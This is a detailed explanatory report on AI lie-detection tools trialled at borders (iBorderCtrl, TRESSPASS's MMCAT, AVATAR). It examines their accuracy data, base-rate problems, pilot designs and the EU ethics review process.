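Interviewers also affect the behaviour they observe. In an experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, a mock police officer fidgeted with his fingers during half of the interviews. Guilty and innocent suspects both fidgeted more in response, and observers then judged them more deceptive. This could be a serious problem for an avatar that reacts to scores. If the software wrongly scores one answer as deceptive, the avatar may turn sterner and the traveller may get more nervous, which may raise the next score.

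### The suitcase experiment

The 2018 experiment imitated an airport check. All participants packed a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. The 15 truthful participants then answered questions under their own names and about a real friend or relative. The 17 liars each got a false name, a short life history and an invented relative in the EU, and an assistant put a forbidden item in their perfume box. Depending on the group, the item was a test tube presented as an infectious hazard, soap powder presented as drugs, or seeds. Some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning such material into a weapon, because the researchers wanted lies with different emotional weight.

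Each participant then faced a still picture of a uniformed guard while a synthetic voice asked 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" A researcher controlled the questions remotely, and a webcam filmed the answers. The paper's abstract gives 30 participants, but its description of the data lists 32. The recordings produced 86,586 one-second samples, about half of them from liars.

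O'Shea and colleagues tested their networks in two ways. In the first, they divided the samples at random, using 10% for testing and the rest for training and tuning. The best network correctly classified 96.55% of the truthful samples and 96.78% of the deceptive ones. But each participant had contributed about 2,700 samples from only 13 answers, so neighbouring samples must overlap almost completely. A network could score well by recognising a face that had been labelled "liar" in training. The developers themselves point out that the training data included the same people. The result therefore doesn't show how well the networks would perform on strangers.

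For a fairer test, they set aside one truthful person and one liar at random, trained on the other 30 participants and then tested the network on the pair. They did this nine times:

| Run | Truthful person | Accuracy | Liar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
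| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |
| Average | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

The averages are well above chance, but they come from nine truthful people and nine liars, and the results varied very widely between them. In run 5 the network classified almost everything as truthful, and in run 8 it classified most of it as lies. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 94% for truthful people and 47% to 100% for liars, so the result for liars is compatible with chance. The researchers had set out to show that the method beats chance by a statistically significant margin, but they report no significance test. They also adjusted the cut-off scores by hand on data from this same experiment, which tends to make results look better than they are.

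The table also shows a pattern that the developers don't discuss. Seven of the ten women were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. Sex was one of the network's 38 inputs, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), so the network could have learned to associate women with lying. In the nine runs, it was right 87% of the time on average for female liars but only 57% for male ones, and its accuracy for the one truthful woman in those runs was the lowest for any truthful participant. With so few people this could be coincidence, but it's what one would expect if the network had learned that association.

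The developers acknowledged that the mix of sexes and ethnic groups might have affected the results, and they wanted more data. Hall and Clapton (2021), in *Programming the machine*, expect such a system to be less accurate for anyone who is not a European man, and they worry most about asylum seekers and LGBT travellers. This is a prediction, because 32 participants, 22 of them white Europeans, are too few to measure error rates for separate groups.

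Silent Talker's earlier results are also inconclusive. O'Shea and colleagues give its accuracy as 74% to 87%, depending on the condition. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, an article in the technology assessment journal TATuP, cite the same 2006 paper for a range of 63% to 70%, from 39 people.

Other numbers have circulated in politics. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Den Boer en Verhoeven* (2018), two members of the Dutch lower house asked the government to confirm that the project had tested its system on just 34 people and found it 76% accurate. The justice minister confirmed neither number and said he did not know the specific conditions of the pilot. The developers' paper has 32 participants, and its result for truthful people rounds to 76%.

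### Screening a million travellers

Suppose the 76% accuracy figure is correct for liars and truthful people alike, and that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 travellers interviewed lie about something that matters. For each million travellers, the tool would flag 760 of the liars and miss 240. It would also flag 24% of the 999,000 truthful travellers, or 239,760 people. Of the 240,520 people flagged, about one in 316 would be lying. Spending five minutes on each would take guards about 20,000 hours.

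This happens because truthful travellers outnumber liars by 999 to one, so a modest error rate among them produces far more flags than a good detection rate among the liars. The general formula is

share of flagged people who lie = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of liars that the tool flags, f the share of truthful people it flags by mistake, and p the base rate, the share of liars among everyone tested. The result depends heavily on both the tool and the travellers:

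| Accuracy for both groups | 1 in 1,000 lies | 1 in 100 lies | 1 in 20 lies | 1 in 4 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 7% | 33% |
| 76% | 0.32% | 3.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8% | 32% | 75% |
| 99% | 9% | 50% | 84% | 97% |

If one traveller in 1,000 lies, and a lie detector correctly classifies 99% of both liars and truthful travellers, 10 of every 11 people it flags will be telling the truth. A detector that catches 76% of liars would have to wrongly flag no more than about one truthful traveller in 1,300 for half of its flags to be correct.

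Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik did the same calculation with the developers' exact averages and a base rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 travellers, the system would catch about 37 of the 50 liars and flag 232 truthful people, so 13.69% of its flags would be correct. The US National Research Council had concluded in 2003 that even a polygraph as accurate as its sellers claimed would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening a population with few offenders.

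One reasonable defence of the software is that guards could use a flag to choose whom to search, without treating it as proof of lying. A guard who can search only a few people would find about three times as many liars among flagged travellers as in a random selection. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying, that means 3.2 liars per 1,000 searches instead of one. But this works only if the 76% holds for real travellers and smugglers don't learn to beat the test. Guards could also become less careful with the 240 liars whom the software clears.

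### The critics' other objections

Accuracy aside, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik question the chain of assumptions behind the design: that small movements reveal a mental state, that the mental state reveals a lie, and that the lie reveals guilt or danger. Each assumption can fail separately. Someone may lie to a border guard about a family quarrel, and a woman who does not know there are drugs in her suitcase will truthfully deny having any. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found no earlier research in the project's public documents that supported the whole chain.

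Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also suspect overfitting, meaning that a model has learned the peculiarities of its examples and will fail on new ones. The networks had 38 inputs but only 30 people to learn from. Tens of thousands of samples do not solve this, because samples from one person resemble each other, just as 1,000 photographs of one dog are a poor basis for recognising dogs. The two researchers had no access to the data and could not prove overfitting, but the large swings between the nine runs are consistent with it.

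The camera's frame rate also raises doubts. Micro-expressions can last as little as a 25th of a second, and researchers usually film them at 200 frames per second. iBorderCtrl's webcams recorded only 30, so the shortest expressions would appear in about one frame. The developers describe the microgestures they measure as even more fine-grained than micro-expressions, so the low frame rate would be a problem for those too.

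Minkin and Brandner first note that experts disagree about whether micro-expressions indicate deceit or only suppressed emotion, and about whether people in all cultures express emotions alike. In a survey by Ekman himself, only 16% of emotion researchers favoured the classification of emotions that his theory implies. But Minkin and Brandner concede that disagreement among experts does not rule out using a tool. Whether it can reliably separate lies from truth matters far more than whether experts agree on the theory.

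O'Shea and colleagues argue that a tool to support border guards is worth using only if it outperforms human experts. They compare Silent Talker's accuracy of 74.6%, the average of the two results from 2018, with the 76.7% that trained parole officers reached in one study. This is the weaker part of their argument. Vrij and colleagues report that professionals did no better than laypeople in the large 2006 meta-analysis, so the parole officers are probably an exception. O'Shea and colleagues did not have border guards and the software judge the same interviews, which would have been a better test.

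### TNO's reply

The Dutch research institute TNO worked on MMCAT, the interview tool in TRESSPASS. In 2026 it responded to journalists' questions with an explanation titled *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*. MMCAT recorded sound and video, and a trained interviewer was to consult it on a screen. TNO rejects the name "lie detector" because the tool gave no verdict and no automatic score that led directly to action.

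TNO accepts that scientists are right to doubt a fully automatic lie detector, but argues that much of the research against reading lies from behaviour ignores conditions under which it might work. In TNO's view, a trained person should steer the conversation and make the decision, relying mainly on analysis of what the interviewee says, with physical behaviour as an addition. TNO also says the interviewer needs a personal baseline, a record of how the interviewee normally behaves, and should know that stress and other mental states can have many causes. The interviewer would then look for behaviour that is unusual for that person, rather than for movements that mean lying in everybody.

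The argument about speech has good support. In the 2006 meta-analysis, observers who could only hear the speaker were right 63% of the time, 11 points more than those who could only see the speaker. Truth tellers tend to give as much detail as they remember, while liars tend to avoid details that an investigator could check, and some interview techniques exploit this difference. *I Told You So!* also describes what people say as a better guide to deception than how they behave. These findings support better interviewing, but they do not show that a camera adds anything to it.

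There is less evidence for the personal baseline. Investigators often learn to watch a suspect during small talk and look for changes when the serious questions begin. Vrij and colleagues object that small talk and an accusation are different situations, so honest people will behave differently too. They knew of no research comparing liars and truth tellers in both situations. TNO's own example is a personal lie detector that one researcher made for Donald Trump's written texts. Guards have far less material on most travellers.

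MMCAT did not meet TNO's conditions either. Its developers chose the indicators using a card-game experiment, in which they looked for behaviour associated with lying in general, without a baseline for each person. TRESSPASS did not study interview strategies, or how guards could obtain personal baselines for large numbers of travellers. TNO acknowledges all this and rates MMCAT as the least mature of the project's 17 components. Its reply therefore describes a hypothetical tool, and the criticism of behavioural cues still applies to the one that TRESSPASS tried out.

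TNO has a better answer to the base-rate problem. In the TRESSPASS concept, guards would interview only travellers whom earlier screening had marked as a possible serious threat, and the project's researchers recommended against using MMCAT for irregular migration. If one in four interviewees were lying, about half the people flagged by a tool with 76% accuracy would be liars. But the earlier screening would have to produce such a group, and the project did not examine how well guards detected lies with MMCAT. TNO also argues that an interview needs less certainty than a trial. That is true for a decision to ask more questions, but TNO says the guard also decides during this interview whether to detain the traveller.

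### Newer systems and language models

Since Silent Talker, many other researchers have trained software to detect lies. In *Deception detection with machine learning*, Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 81 studies from 2011 to 2021, which reported performance between 51% and 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. The reviewers could not combine the results because the methods and data differed too much, and they found few real-life datasets in which anyone had established who was lying.

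High accuracy in this field can mean very little. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* discusses a study in which researchers reached high accuracy with four participants and took this as evidence that certain facial and head movements indicate deception. This assumes the network found signs of lying, when it may have found something peculiar to those four people or to the room.

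Tests of a lie detection system are more informative when they use a dataset the system was not trained on. The organisers of two competitions, *SVC 2025* (2025) and *SVC 2026* (2026), adopted this method because systems that do well on their own data often fail elsewhere. *DecepGPT* (2026) was right 87.82% of the time on recordings from real trials, better than any competing system. When its developers trained it on two other datasets and tested it on a third, accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%, with an average of 60.11%. Without the developers' improvements, the average was 51.94%, barely above chance. The improvements helped, but a border authority would have to expect accuracy closer to 60% than to 88%, because its travellers are not in the training data. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying, and the system is right 60% of the time about both liars and truthful travellers, about one flag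 in 667 will be correct.

Even the result from the trials has a weakness. The team that collected the recordings labelled speakers as liars or truth tellers based on verdicts, which are sometimes wrong, and on testimony that the police had verified.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could shift automated lie detection from analysing faces to analysing words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) compares several of these models on three datasets, covering online, laboratory and courtroom deception. It describes them as promising because they can pick up subtle cues in language and combine text with images and sound. TNO expects they may soon help analyse what people say in interviews, and police in Spain have already used simpler software on written statements.

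A language model could be useful at a border without detecting lies. It could compare a traveller's story with a hotel booking and flag any dates that differ, which a guard could check in a minute. A model that judges sincerity from wording would face the same problem as Silent Talker. Its developers would need many real border interviews, in the languages travellers speak, and reliable knowledge of who had lied in them.

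## What the border pilots tested

Unlike laboratory studies of lie detection, a trial at a real border can test a tool on people like those who cross there, in the place where guards would use it. Between 2011 and 2021, three publicly funded projects took such tools to border posts: iBorderCtrl, TRESSPASS and AVATAR, an interview kiosk from the University of Arizona. Their trials mostly measured whether the equipment ran and whether guards and travellers liked it, and seldom measured how often the software was wrong.

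### iBorderCtrl in Hungary, Latvia and Greece

In the iBorderCtrl pilots, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, a traveller uploaded an image of their passport for the online interview and received a QR code at the end. At the crossing, a guard scanned the code with a tablet, took fingerprints and compared the face from the interview with the passport. The tablet showed a score out of 100. The system rated the traveller as medium or high risk depending on how many answers it judged false.

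The project called the test voluntary, but accounts differ on who the volunteers were. In *Parliamentary question* (2020), an answer to the European Parliament, the home affairs commissioner Ylva Johansson wrote that the project had reported using only its own staff in the trials covered by the media. However, a journalist from The Intercept took the test in 2019, before crossing the border between Serbia and Hungary, so not everyone who took it was on the project's staff. Staff are also poor test subjects for a lie detector because they may know the questions and how the system works, have nothing at stake at the border, and probably want the project to succeed.

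The pilots produced no figure for the lie detector's accuracy. Patrick Breyer asked two parliamentary questions about it and says the commissioner had to admit that the project had not evaluated what share of participants the software classed as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others. Breyer was suing for the release of the project's documents and is not a neutral source, but the partners' public summary contains no error rate either. The lack of a figure for the share of people flagged is particularly hard to explain, because the partners only had to count the software's verdicts.

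The lack of a comparison between groups is serious because the developers already knew their laboratory sample was unbalanced by sex and ethnic group. During the pilots, Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. Trials in three countries were an obvious chance to check whether it did.

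In a 2019 statement that Breyer quotes, the Commission claimed that a technical review had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, "including the statistical significance of the automatic deception detection system". The developers' paper contains no significance test. Even a significant result would only mean that the software probably does better than guessing, and a tool that is right 55% of the time can reach significance with enough participants.

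By March 2020 the Commission maintained that iBorderCtrl "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". The partners reported that the work had validated the basic concept. The two statements are compatible only if "validated" means that the parts of the system worked together, from the interview at home to the guard's tablet.

### What one journalist's test can show

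The Intercept's reporter answered all 16 questions honestly. The software classed four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian police officer who looked at her results said the system suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. The reporter saw the results only after requesting her data under European privacy law.

A single test by a journalist proves that false positives happen, which nobody had disputed, but it cannot show how common they are. Even a tool that wrongly flags only one truthful traveller in 40 will sometimes flag a truthful journalist on a single try.

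The result is also about what would be expected from the developers' laboratory figures, in which the software's average accuracy for truthful people was 75.55%. If this means that it misjudges each truthful answer 24.45% of the time, it will misjudge 3.9 answers out of 16 on average. If the errors are also independent, 99% of truthful travellers will have at least one answer marked as false, and more than half will have four or more. In practice, errors would probably cluster in certain people, since the software did far worse on some truthful participants than on others. Still, the number of false positives must depend heavily on how many "false" answers the system tolerates before it raises the risk rating.

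A pilot could have settled the matter with a manageable number of volunteers. To measure a false positive rate of about 24% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the partners would have needed

1.96² × 0.2445 × 0.7555 / 0.05² ≈ 284

truthful people. They would have needed about 300 liars to measure equally well how many the software misses. AVATAR's developers interviewed almost 260 people at a single American border post.

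### How TNO and VicarVision built MMCAT

TRESSPASS tried out a different tool, MMCAT, which TNO and the Dutch company VicarVision built partly on VicarVision's existing product, FaceReader. FaceReader could already register many of the behaviours they were interested in. MMCAT also suggested possible explanations for the behaviour it registered, such as an emotion.

The developers chose their indicators from a card game, which was a doubtful model for a border interview. The rules of a card game allow bluffing, and the player risks little by it. The behaviour that accompanies bluffing may be absent in a practised smuggler and common in a nervous tourist. AlgorithmWatch learned from one of the project's ethics reports that the developers also used videos of American criminal trials.

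Whether MMCAT was a lie detector is disputed. While the project was running, its website said "Yes, in the general sense" in answer to whether it studied lie detectors, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021). TNO and VicarVision later rejected the term. Two researchers who study deception disagree with them in Investico's *Verantwoording onderzoek AI aan de Europese buitengrens*, a Dutch account of how journalists investigated EU border projects. Bruno Verschuere of the University of Amsterdam defines a lie detector as a test that uses a signal, technique or measurement to tell truth from lying, and he thinks MMCAT clearly is one. Bennett Kleinberg of Tilburg University agrees that it has the same purpose as a lie detector. The card game supports their view, because the developers chose indicators by how well they correlated with lying, even if they left the guard to judge whether someone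 was lying.

### MMCAT in Poland and Greece

TRESSPASS held pilots in the Netherlands, Poland and Greece. TNO considered MMCAT disproportionate to irregular migration, the only threat the Dutch pilot covered, so guards used it only in Poland and Greece. The partners recorded what happened there in TRESSPASS's *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021).

At Terespol, on Poland's border with Belarus, twelve people took turns playing travellers and border guards. Each traveller carried a card that imitated a passport page, with instructions on the back about who they were, what to answer, and whether to act nervous or calm. Officers used MMCAT to interview two of these characters in the second line, where travellers who have aroused suspicion are questioned more thoroughly. At the cruise terminal in Piraeus, guards used it to interview volunteers playing malicious travellers.

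Neither arrangement could show how well the tool worked. Software that registers nervousness in someone whose card says "nervous" has detected acted nervousness. And because all the interviewees in Greece played malicious travellers, the pilot there could not measure how often guards would wrongly suspect honest ones.

What the partners measured was the officers' opinion. Two Polish and three Greek officers filled in a questionnaire, on which 1 meant that they disagreed with a statement and 5 that they agreed:

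| Statement | Poland (2 officers) | Greece (3 officers) |
|---|---|---|
| MMCAT is helpful in an interview | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| The screen layout is good | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| The screen should show more information | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| The screen should show less information | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The meaning of the indicators is clear | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| The indicators are helpful | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| The training material was sufficient | 4.0 | 5.0 |
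| Average, as the partners reported it | 3.43 | 4.14 |

The partners credited the higher Greek average to improvements they made after the Polish pilot. But the average included ratings of the statement that the screen should show less information, so a stronger complaint raised the score. They also seem to have miscalculated, since the Greek answers average 4.0. Without the two statements about the amount of information, the averages are 3.7 and 4.1. With two officers in one country and three in another, a difference of that size means very little. The officers' rating of the indicators themselves, the part of the tool that matters most for detecting lies, was slightly lower in the Greek pilot.

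None of the statements covered whether MMCAT had been right, but the feedback from Greece included reliability among the tool's main strengths. One Polish officer had hoped for a fully automated system, and one Greek officer had expected a clearer decision until the partners explained again that the tool was only meant to assist. The partners called this a warning about possible misuse of such technology.

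The partners measured errors in other components. In Poland they reported 99.3% accuracy for a thermal sensor that detects face masks. In Greece their video tracking software confused one traveller with another for 692 of 14,778 seconds (4.7%). These errors are easy to count, because anyone can see whether a volunteer is wearing a mask. The partners had also asked how likely the whole system was to produce false positives. They gave no figure for either country, writing that the probability "could be lower" in Poland, thanks to many sources of information including MMCAT, and "could be considered relatively low" in Greece.

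In their pilot report, the partners wrote that MMCAT "worked well" and had helped officers to find malicious travellers. TRESSPASS was more careful in its answers to frequently asked questions, stating that the pilots did not validate effectiveness at real operational crossing points, which was beyond the project's ambition. The partners recommended moving several components, including the mask sensor, up to technology readiness level 8, but sending MMCAT back for another round of design and testing at level 6. They wrote that MMCAT had worked as specified, but that they were not sure how good the specifications had been.

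### AVATAR in Poland, Arizona and Romania

AVATAR is older than both EU projects. The University of Arizona developed the system through BORDERS, a research centre it leads, with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. A virtual officer on the kiosk's screen asks questions while sensors such as cameras, microphones and eye trackers record the person's reactions. The team had already run a laboratory experiment of the kind that can measure accuracy. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik recount that the team randomly assigned 164 participants to be guilty or innocent of a staged crime. Participants could earn a $50 bonus if professional interviewers judged them truthful. The researchers disqualified 18% for confessing or not completing their tasks.

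In autumn 2011 the developers took a prototype of the Avatar kiosk to Poland. According to Route Fifty's *Avatar screens border-crossers in Arizona* (2012), European border guards built fake bombs, packed them in suitcases and tried to get past the kiosk. It flagged all the "bombers" but also some people it should have cleared, and Doug Derrick, one of the developers, took this as a sign that more work was needed. The test could measure detection because the researchers knew who was carrying a fake bomb. But Route Fifty gives no numbers, and the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of false positives, since a kiosk that flagged everybody would also have caught every bomber.

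*The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter* (Elkins, Derrick and Gariup, 2012) reports a field experiment with EU border guards that examined the voices and eye movements of people pretending to be someone else. Monica Gariup worked in Frontex's research unit, so the agency took part in the science as well as the field trials. *The Face of an Imposter*, a later paper by Elkins, Sun and colleagues, explains that researchers usually motivate participants to lie with money, and that it is hard to make them want to succeed. The team therefore chose lies whose content would motivate the participants. But border guards are unusual test subjects because they know how document checks work and are used to the setting, so they may be a poor guide to how a family on its first trip to Europe would behave.

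The best-documented AVATAR trial took place at Nogales, Arizona, on the Mexican border. The participants were applicants to SENTRI, a US programme that gives pre-approved, low-risk travellers a faster lane. Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* says the first test ran from December to March, before an updated version arrived in 2012. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports that the kiosk completed 258 interviews over two tests.

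Officers normally ask each applicant 20 standard questions. The researchers turned these into yes-or-no questions because the speech recognition could reliably recognise only three words, "yes", "no" and "repeat". Partly because they had six weeks to prepare for the first test, they analysed only the applicants' voices and not data from the other sensors. The software compared each answer with the applicant's own normal way of speaking and flagged large deviations, so applicants who were nervous throughout should not have stood out. An officer could see the flags on a tablet and ask more about those subjects.

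Most of what the researchers learned was practical. Background noise and fast speech caused speech recognition errors. The kiosk was the wrong height for some applicants. When Spanish became available in the second test, 47% chose it. Officers had a better opinion of the virtual officer once it wore formal clothes. Nunamaker and colleagues concluded that they had validated the kiosk's operational feasibility and that applicants had received it well. They left the question of how well the flags worked to later studies.

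The applicants at Nogales had already passed background checks, and officers reject few of them at this stage, so nearly all were presumably truthful. This made Nogales a poor place to measure how many liars the kiosk catches but a good place to measure false positives, since nearly every flag would have been a mistake. With 258 interviews, the researchers could have estimated the false positive rate to within about five percentage points.

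The developers were less restrained in public. "We've had great success in reliably detecting these anomalies", Derrick said in a CNN interview that Government Technology quoted. In the Nogales test, an anomaly was an answer that sounded different from the applicant's other answers. Software can detect such answers reliably even if none of them is a lie. An applicant's voice may change at a question about foreign travel because he is trying to remember where he went.

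Frontex sponsored and coordinated the next European trial, at Bucharest's Henri Coandă airport from 9 to 13 December 2013. BORDERS (2013) announced it in a press release while it was under way, though Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik date it to 2014. Travellers from around the world were to answer visa questions in their own language after leaving their flights. EU border guards would then receive, on a tablet, a summary of each traveller's behaviour. According to *DHS-Funded Center Experiments*, a press report on the trial, the summaries indicated whether more screening might be needed. Border experts from EU countries, Romanian police cadets and academics were also to take part and give feedback.

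BORDERS's stated aims were to see how people used the kiosk and how it could fit into future border operations. They did not include measuring accuracy, which would have been difficult because the researchers could not easily check whether real travellers were being honest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found that little was known about the results. They write that the same is true of a 2011 trial in which the UK Border Agency used facial and thermal cameras to look for stress and deception at the immigration desk.

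### Acceptance, integration and accuracy

The fake-bomb test in Poland examined accuracy, meaning how often the tool was right about who was lying. The Nogales and Bucharest trials and the MMCAT pilots tested acceptance, meaning whether guards and travellers were willing to use the tools, and integration, meaning whether the tools fitted the place, the equipment and the way guards work. According to the Commission, the iBorderCtrl pilots also tested acceptance and integration.

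Nunamaker and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for testing use and integration rather than accuracy at Nogales. They had little time and money and only one kiosk, and it is hard to know what users need from such a new kind of system until somebody tries it. Fixing practical problems first also makes technical sense, because if a microphone picks up noise from the waiting room, that noise will affect the accuracy results. But this justifies postponing the accuracy test only until the practical problems are solved, and the trial in Bucharest a year or more later again tested use and integration.

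TNO defends its choice differently. It wanted to know whether guards would see value in a stronger interview, and it concludes that they would. To find out, it needed MMCAT to look credible to them. TNO had also expected guards to be unwilling to share their interview strategies with companies in the consortium, so it studied only whether they found the tool useful and practical. It adds that secrecy rules prevent it from discussing how well MMCAT performed. But it also says it investigated only the guards' perception, so it is probably not withholding an accuracy test.

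The researchers could have tested MMCAT despite the real difficulty over interview strategies. Guards could have questioned truthful and lying volunteers by their own methods, without explaining them, half the time with MMCAT and half the time without it, and the researchers could have compared the decisions. The consortium ran a similar experiment, without MMCAT, in the Dutch pilot in April 2021. Border guards assessed travellers with their current system and with two versions of the TRESSPASS interface, and the researchers compared their decisions. TNO's decision to keep real travellers out of the trials was sound and would not have prevented a test of MMCAT, because volunteers told to lie are better for this purpose than travellers whose honesty nobody can check.

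The main weakness in TNO's argument is that it puts asking users before finding out whether the tool works. That order makes sense for a passport scanner, because engineers already know that a machine can read a passport, but whether a machine can detect lies is still an open question. Guards who try a convincing prototype and say they would like such a tool want one that works. Their approval can also encourage interest before there is any evidence that the tool works. TNO itself thinks that some border guard organisations may have become slightly more aware of this technology as one to watch.

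TNO argues that this research also helps it judge other developers' products and advise Dutch organisations about them. An error rate would have been more useful for this than satisfaction scores from five officers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefit claims, tried a voice-based lie detector for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it was not useful.

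## What ethics review examines

Neither iBorderCtrl nor TRESSPASS established how often its lie detection tool was wrong, but both projects had to satisfy ethics reviewers. In the EU's procedure, called the ethics appraisal, outside experts check proposals, and sometimes running projects, for ethical problems, and the funder can refuse or end a grant on ethical grounds. Most of the experts' questions concern the people who take part in the research, rather than whether a machine that helps guards to accuse travellers of lying is accurate enough for the job.

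### The steps of the procedure

The ethics experts come in late. According to the University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025), a factsheet for applicants, the EU keeps this stage apart from the scientific evaluation, and only proposals that have already won funding reach it. The steps are:

1. Self-assessment. In the application, the partners answer a list of yes-or-no questions and explain how they will deal with each problem they have declared.
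2. Screening. Two ethics experts read the whole proposal and the self-assessment, according to slides by the European Commission (2022). They can clear the proposal, or clear it on a condition, such as appointing an ethics adviser. If the problems are serious or complex, they send it on for a full assessment.
3. Assessment. A panel of outside ethics experts examines the difficult cases in depth. It can clear a proposal, set requirements that the partners must meet before or during the project, or refuse clearance. The EU does not fund a proposal without clearance, as BBMRI-ERIC's *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from a European biobank network, explains.
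4. Checks. During the project, experts can examine deliverables and question the partners. If the partners seriously disregard ethical rules, the EU can stop the funding, according to Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *Ethics Review*.

The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) has the same order, from self-assessment to screening.

iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS went through an older version. Under Horizon 2020, the screening experts wrote ethics requirements, which became contractual obligations, such as handing in copies of approvals. Under Horizon Europe, they normally just flag a problem and leave the partners to deal with it under national and European law. Specific requirements are now for serious or complex cases. A cleared project still has duties, because the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement. The change saves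 paperwork, but it also makes more depend on how candidly applicants describe the risks of their own tool. They tend to miss some. In several thousand Horizon 2020 proposals from 2016 to 2019, ethics experts found twice as many issues as the applicants had.

Ethics issues are common and refusals seem to be rare. In figures from October 2023, 57% of eligible Horizon Europe proposals raised at least one ethics issue. Of the projects with signed grants, 89.71% had full ethics clearance, 10.19% had conditional clearance and 0.09% had some other status. A proposal that never gets clearance does not become a signed grant, so these figures give no refusal rate. They also cover the whole programme, and the share with conditional clearance may well be higher among policing and border projects, which are a small minority.

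Only 42% of the Horizon 2020 proposals from 2016 to 2019 got ethics clearance without conditions. The rise to about 90% is probably due more to the new rules, under which screeners no longer attach requirements to ordinary problems, than to better proposals.

### Questions about the research and questions about the tool

Applicants work through nine headings in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021): human embryos, human participants, human cells, personal data, animals, countries outside the EU, environment and safety, artificial intelligence, and anything else. A question about potential misuse of the results applies to all nine. In *Ethics Self-Assessment*, a copy of the form from the German graduate school KSETA, applicants must declare human participants and any interventions on them, including "tracking and tracing".

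Artificial intelligence became a separate heading only with Horizon Europe, as Isidoros Karatzas (2022), the Commission's head of research ethics, said in a presentation. The iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS applicants therefore never had to fill it in. The European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals* reproduces the wording of the requirement, under which applicants who develop, deploy or use AI must now state whether it could raise concerns "related to human rights and values" and how they will address them. Karatzas also told applicants that they must exercise due diligence on the trustworthiness of every AI system that a funded project uses or develops.

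The European Commission goes further in its guide, warning that the way people deploy an AI system "may change the ethical characteristics of the system" and requiring all such systems to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A reviewer could now object to a lie detector because of what it would do to travellers, even if the volunteers in the project were safe. But the AI question requires only a description of concerns and remedies, not an error rate or an independent test, and the tool may not exist yet at this stage.

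A proposal can therefore pass both panels without either one establishing that its methods are scientifically valid. The scientific experts give a single mark for excellence, which can mask a weak component. The ethics experts then review a proposal that has already passed the scientific evaluation. REA has not claimed that either panel must establish validity. According to Breyer, it told the court that a project can get EU funding even if science does not recognise its methods.

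The procedure treats lawfulness in much the same way. As Karatzas notes, the EU does not fund an activity in a member state that forbids it. Here, the activity is the research. Filming a volunteer who has agreed to be interviewed by an avatar can be lawful in a country where no law allows border guards to do the same to travellers.

If an ethics panel demanded advance proof that a doubtful idea works, it would block the research that could supply that proof. This is a decent argument for the narrow scope, as is the fact that laws can change during a project. But these arguments support letting researchers test a lie detector, and they are much weaker if the researchers then run a pilot that cannot show whether it works. Under Horizon 2020, the ethics experts could write binding requirements. Requiring a project to report false positives would have been within their remit, since a wrong verdict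 is a likely harm from such a tool.

### What the iBorderCtrl partners identified as risks

The iBorderCtrl consortium wrote about the legal and ethical implications of its technology in two deliverables, D1.1 and D1.2, and about the applicable EU and national law in another, D2.3. Breyer sued for access to the project's papers, and the EU released many of them with large parts blacked out. The subjects of the withheld passages are public because he lists them. They include:

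- false positives and false negatives
- profiling, and the risk of stigmatising individuals and groups
- human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination
- function creep, which is the gradual use of a tool for purposes other than the original one

The partners discussed ethical principles and fundamental rights for both the research and the operational phase, so they had considered most of the objections that critics later raised. Because their answers remain largely secret, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the analysis. The pilots measured neither false positives nor differences between groups, whatever safeguards the partners had planned.

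The partners also knew that border authorities had no legal basis for using the system. In the communication plan, they wrote that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for deception detection and other technologies. They planned to lobby for new law rather than drop or redesign the lie detector.

### How TRESSPASS protected its volunteers

Far more of TRESSPASS's ethics work is public. Elisa Orrù of the University of Freiburg led it and wrote the main reports with her colleague Marianne Grzondziel. Maria Grazia Porcedda of Trinity College Dublin and Marina Markellou advised them as outside experts.

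The TRESSPASS project's *Periodic ethical report 3* (Orrù and Grzondziel, 2021) covers only the ethics of the research. It leaves out what might happen if an authority used the tools at a working checkpoint, whether the law would allow it and whether the public would accept it, because other tasks in the project covered those questions.

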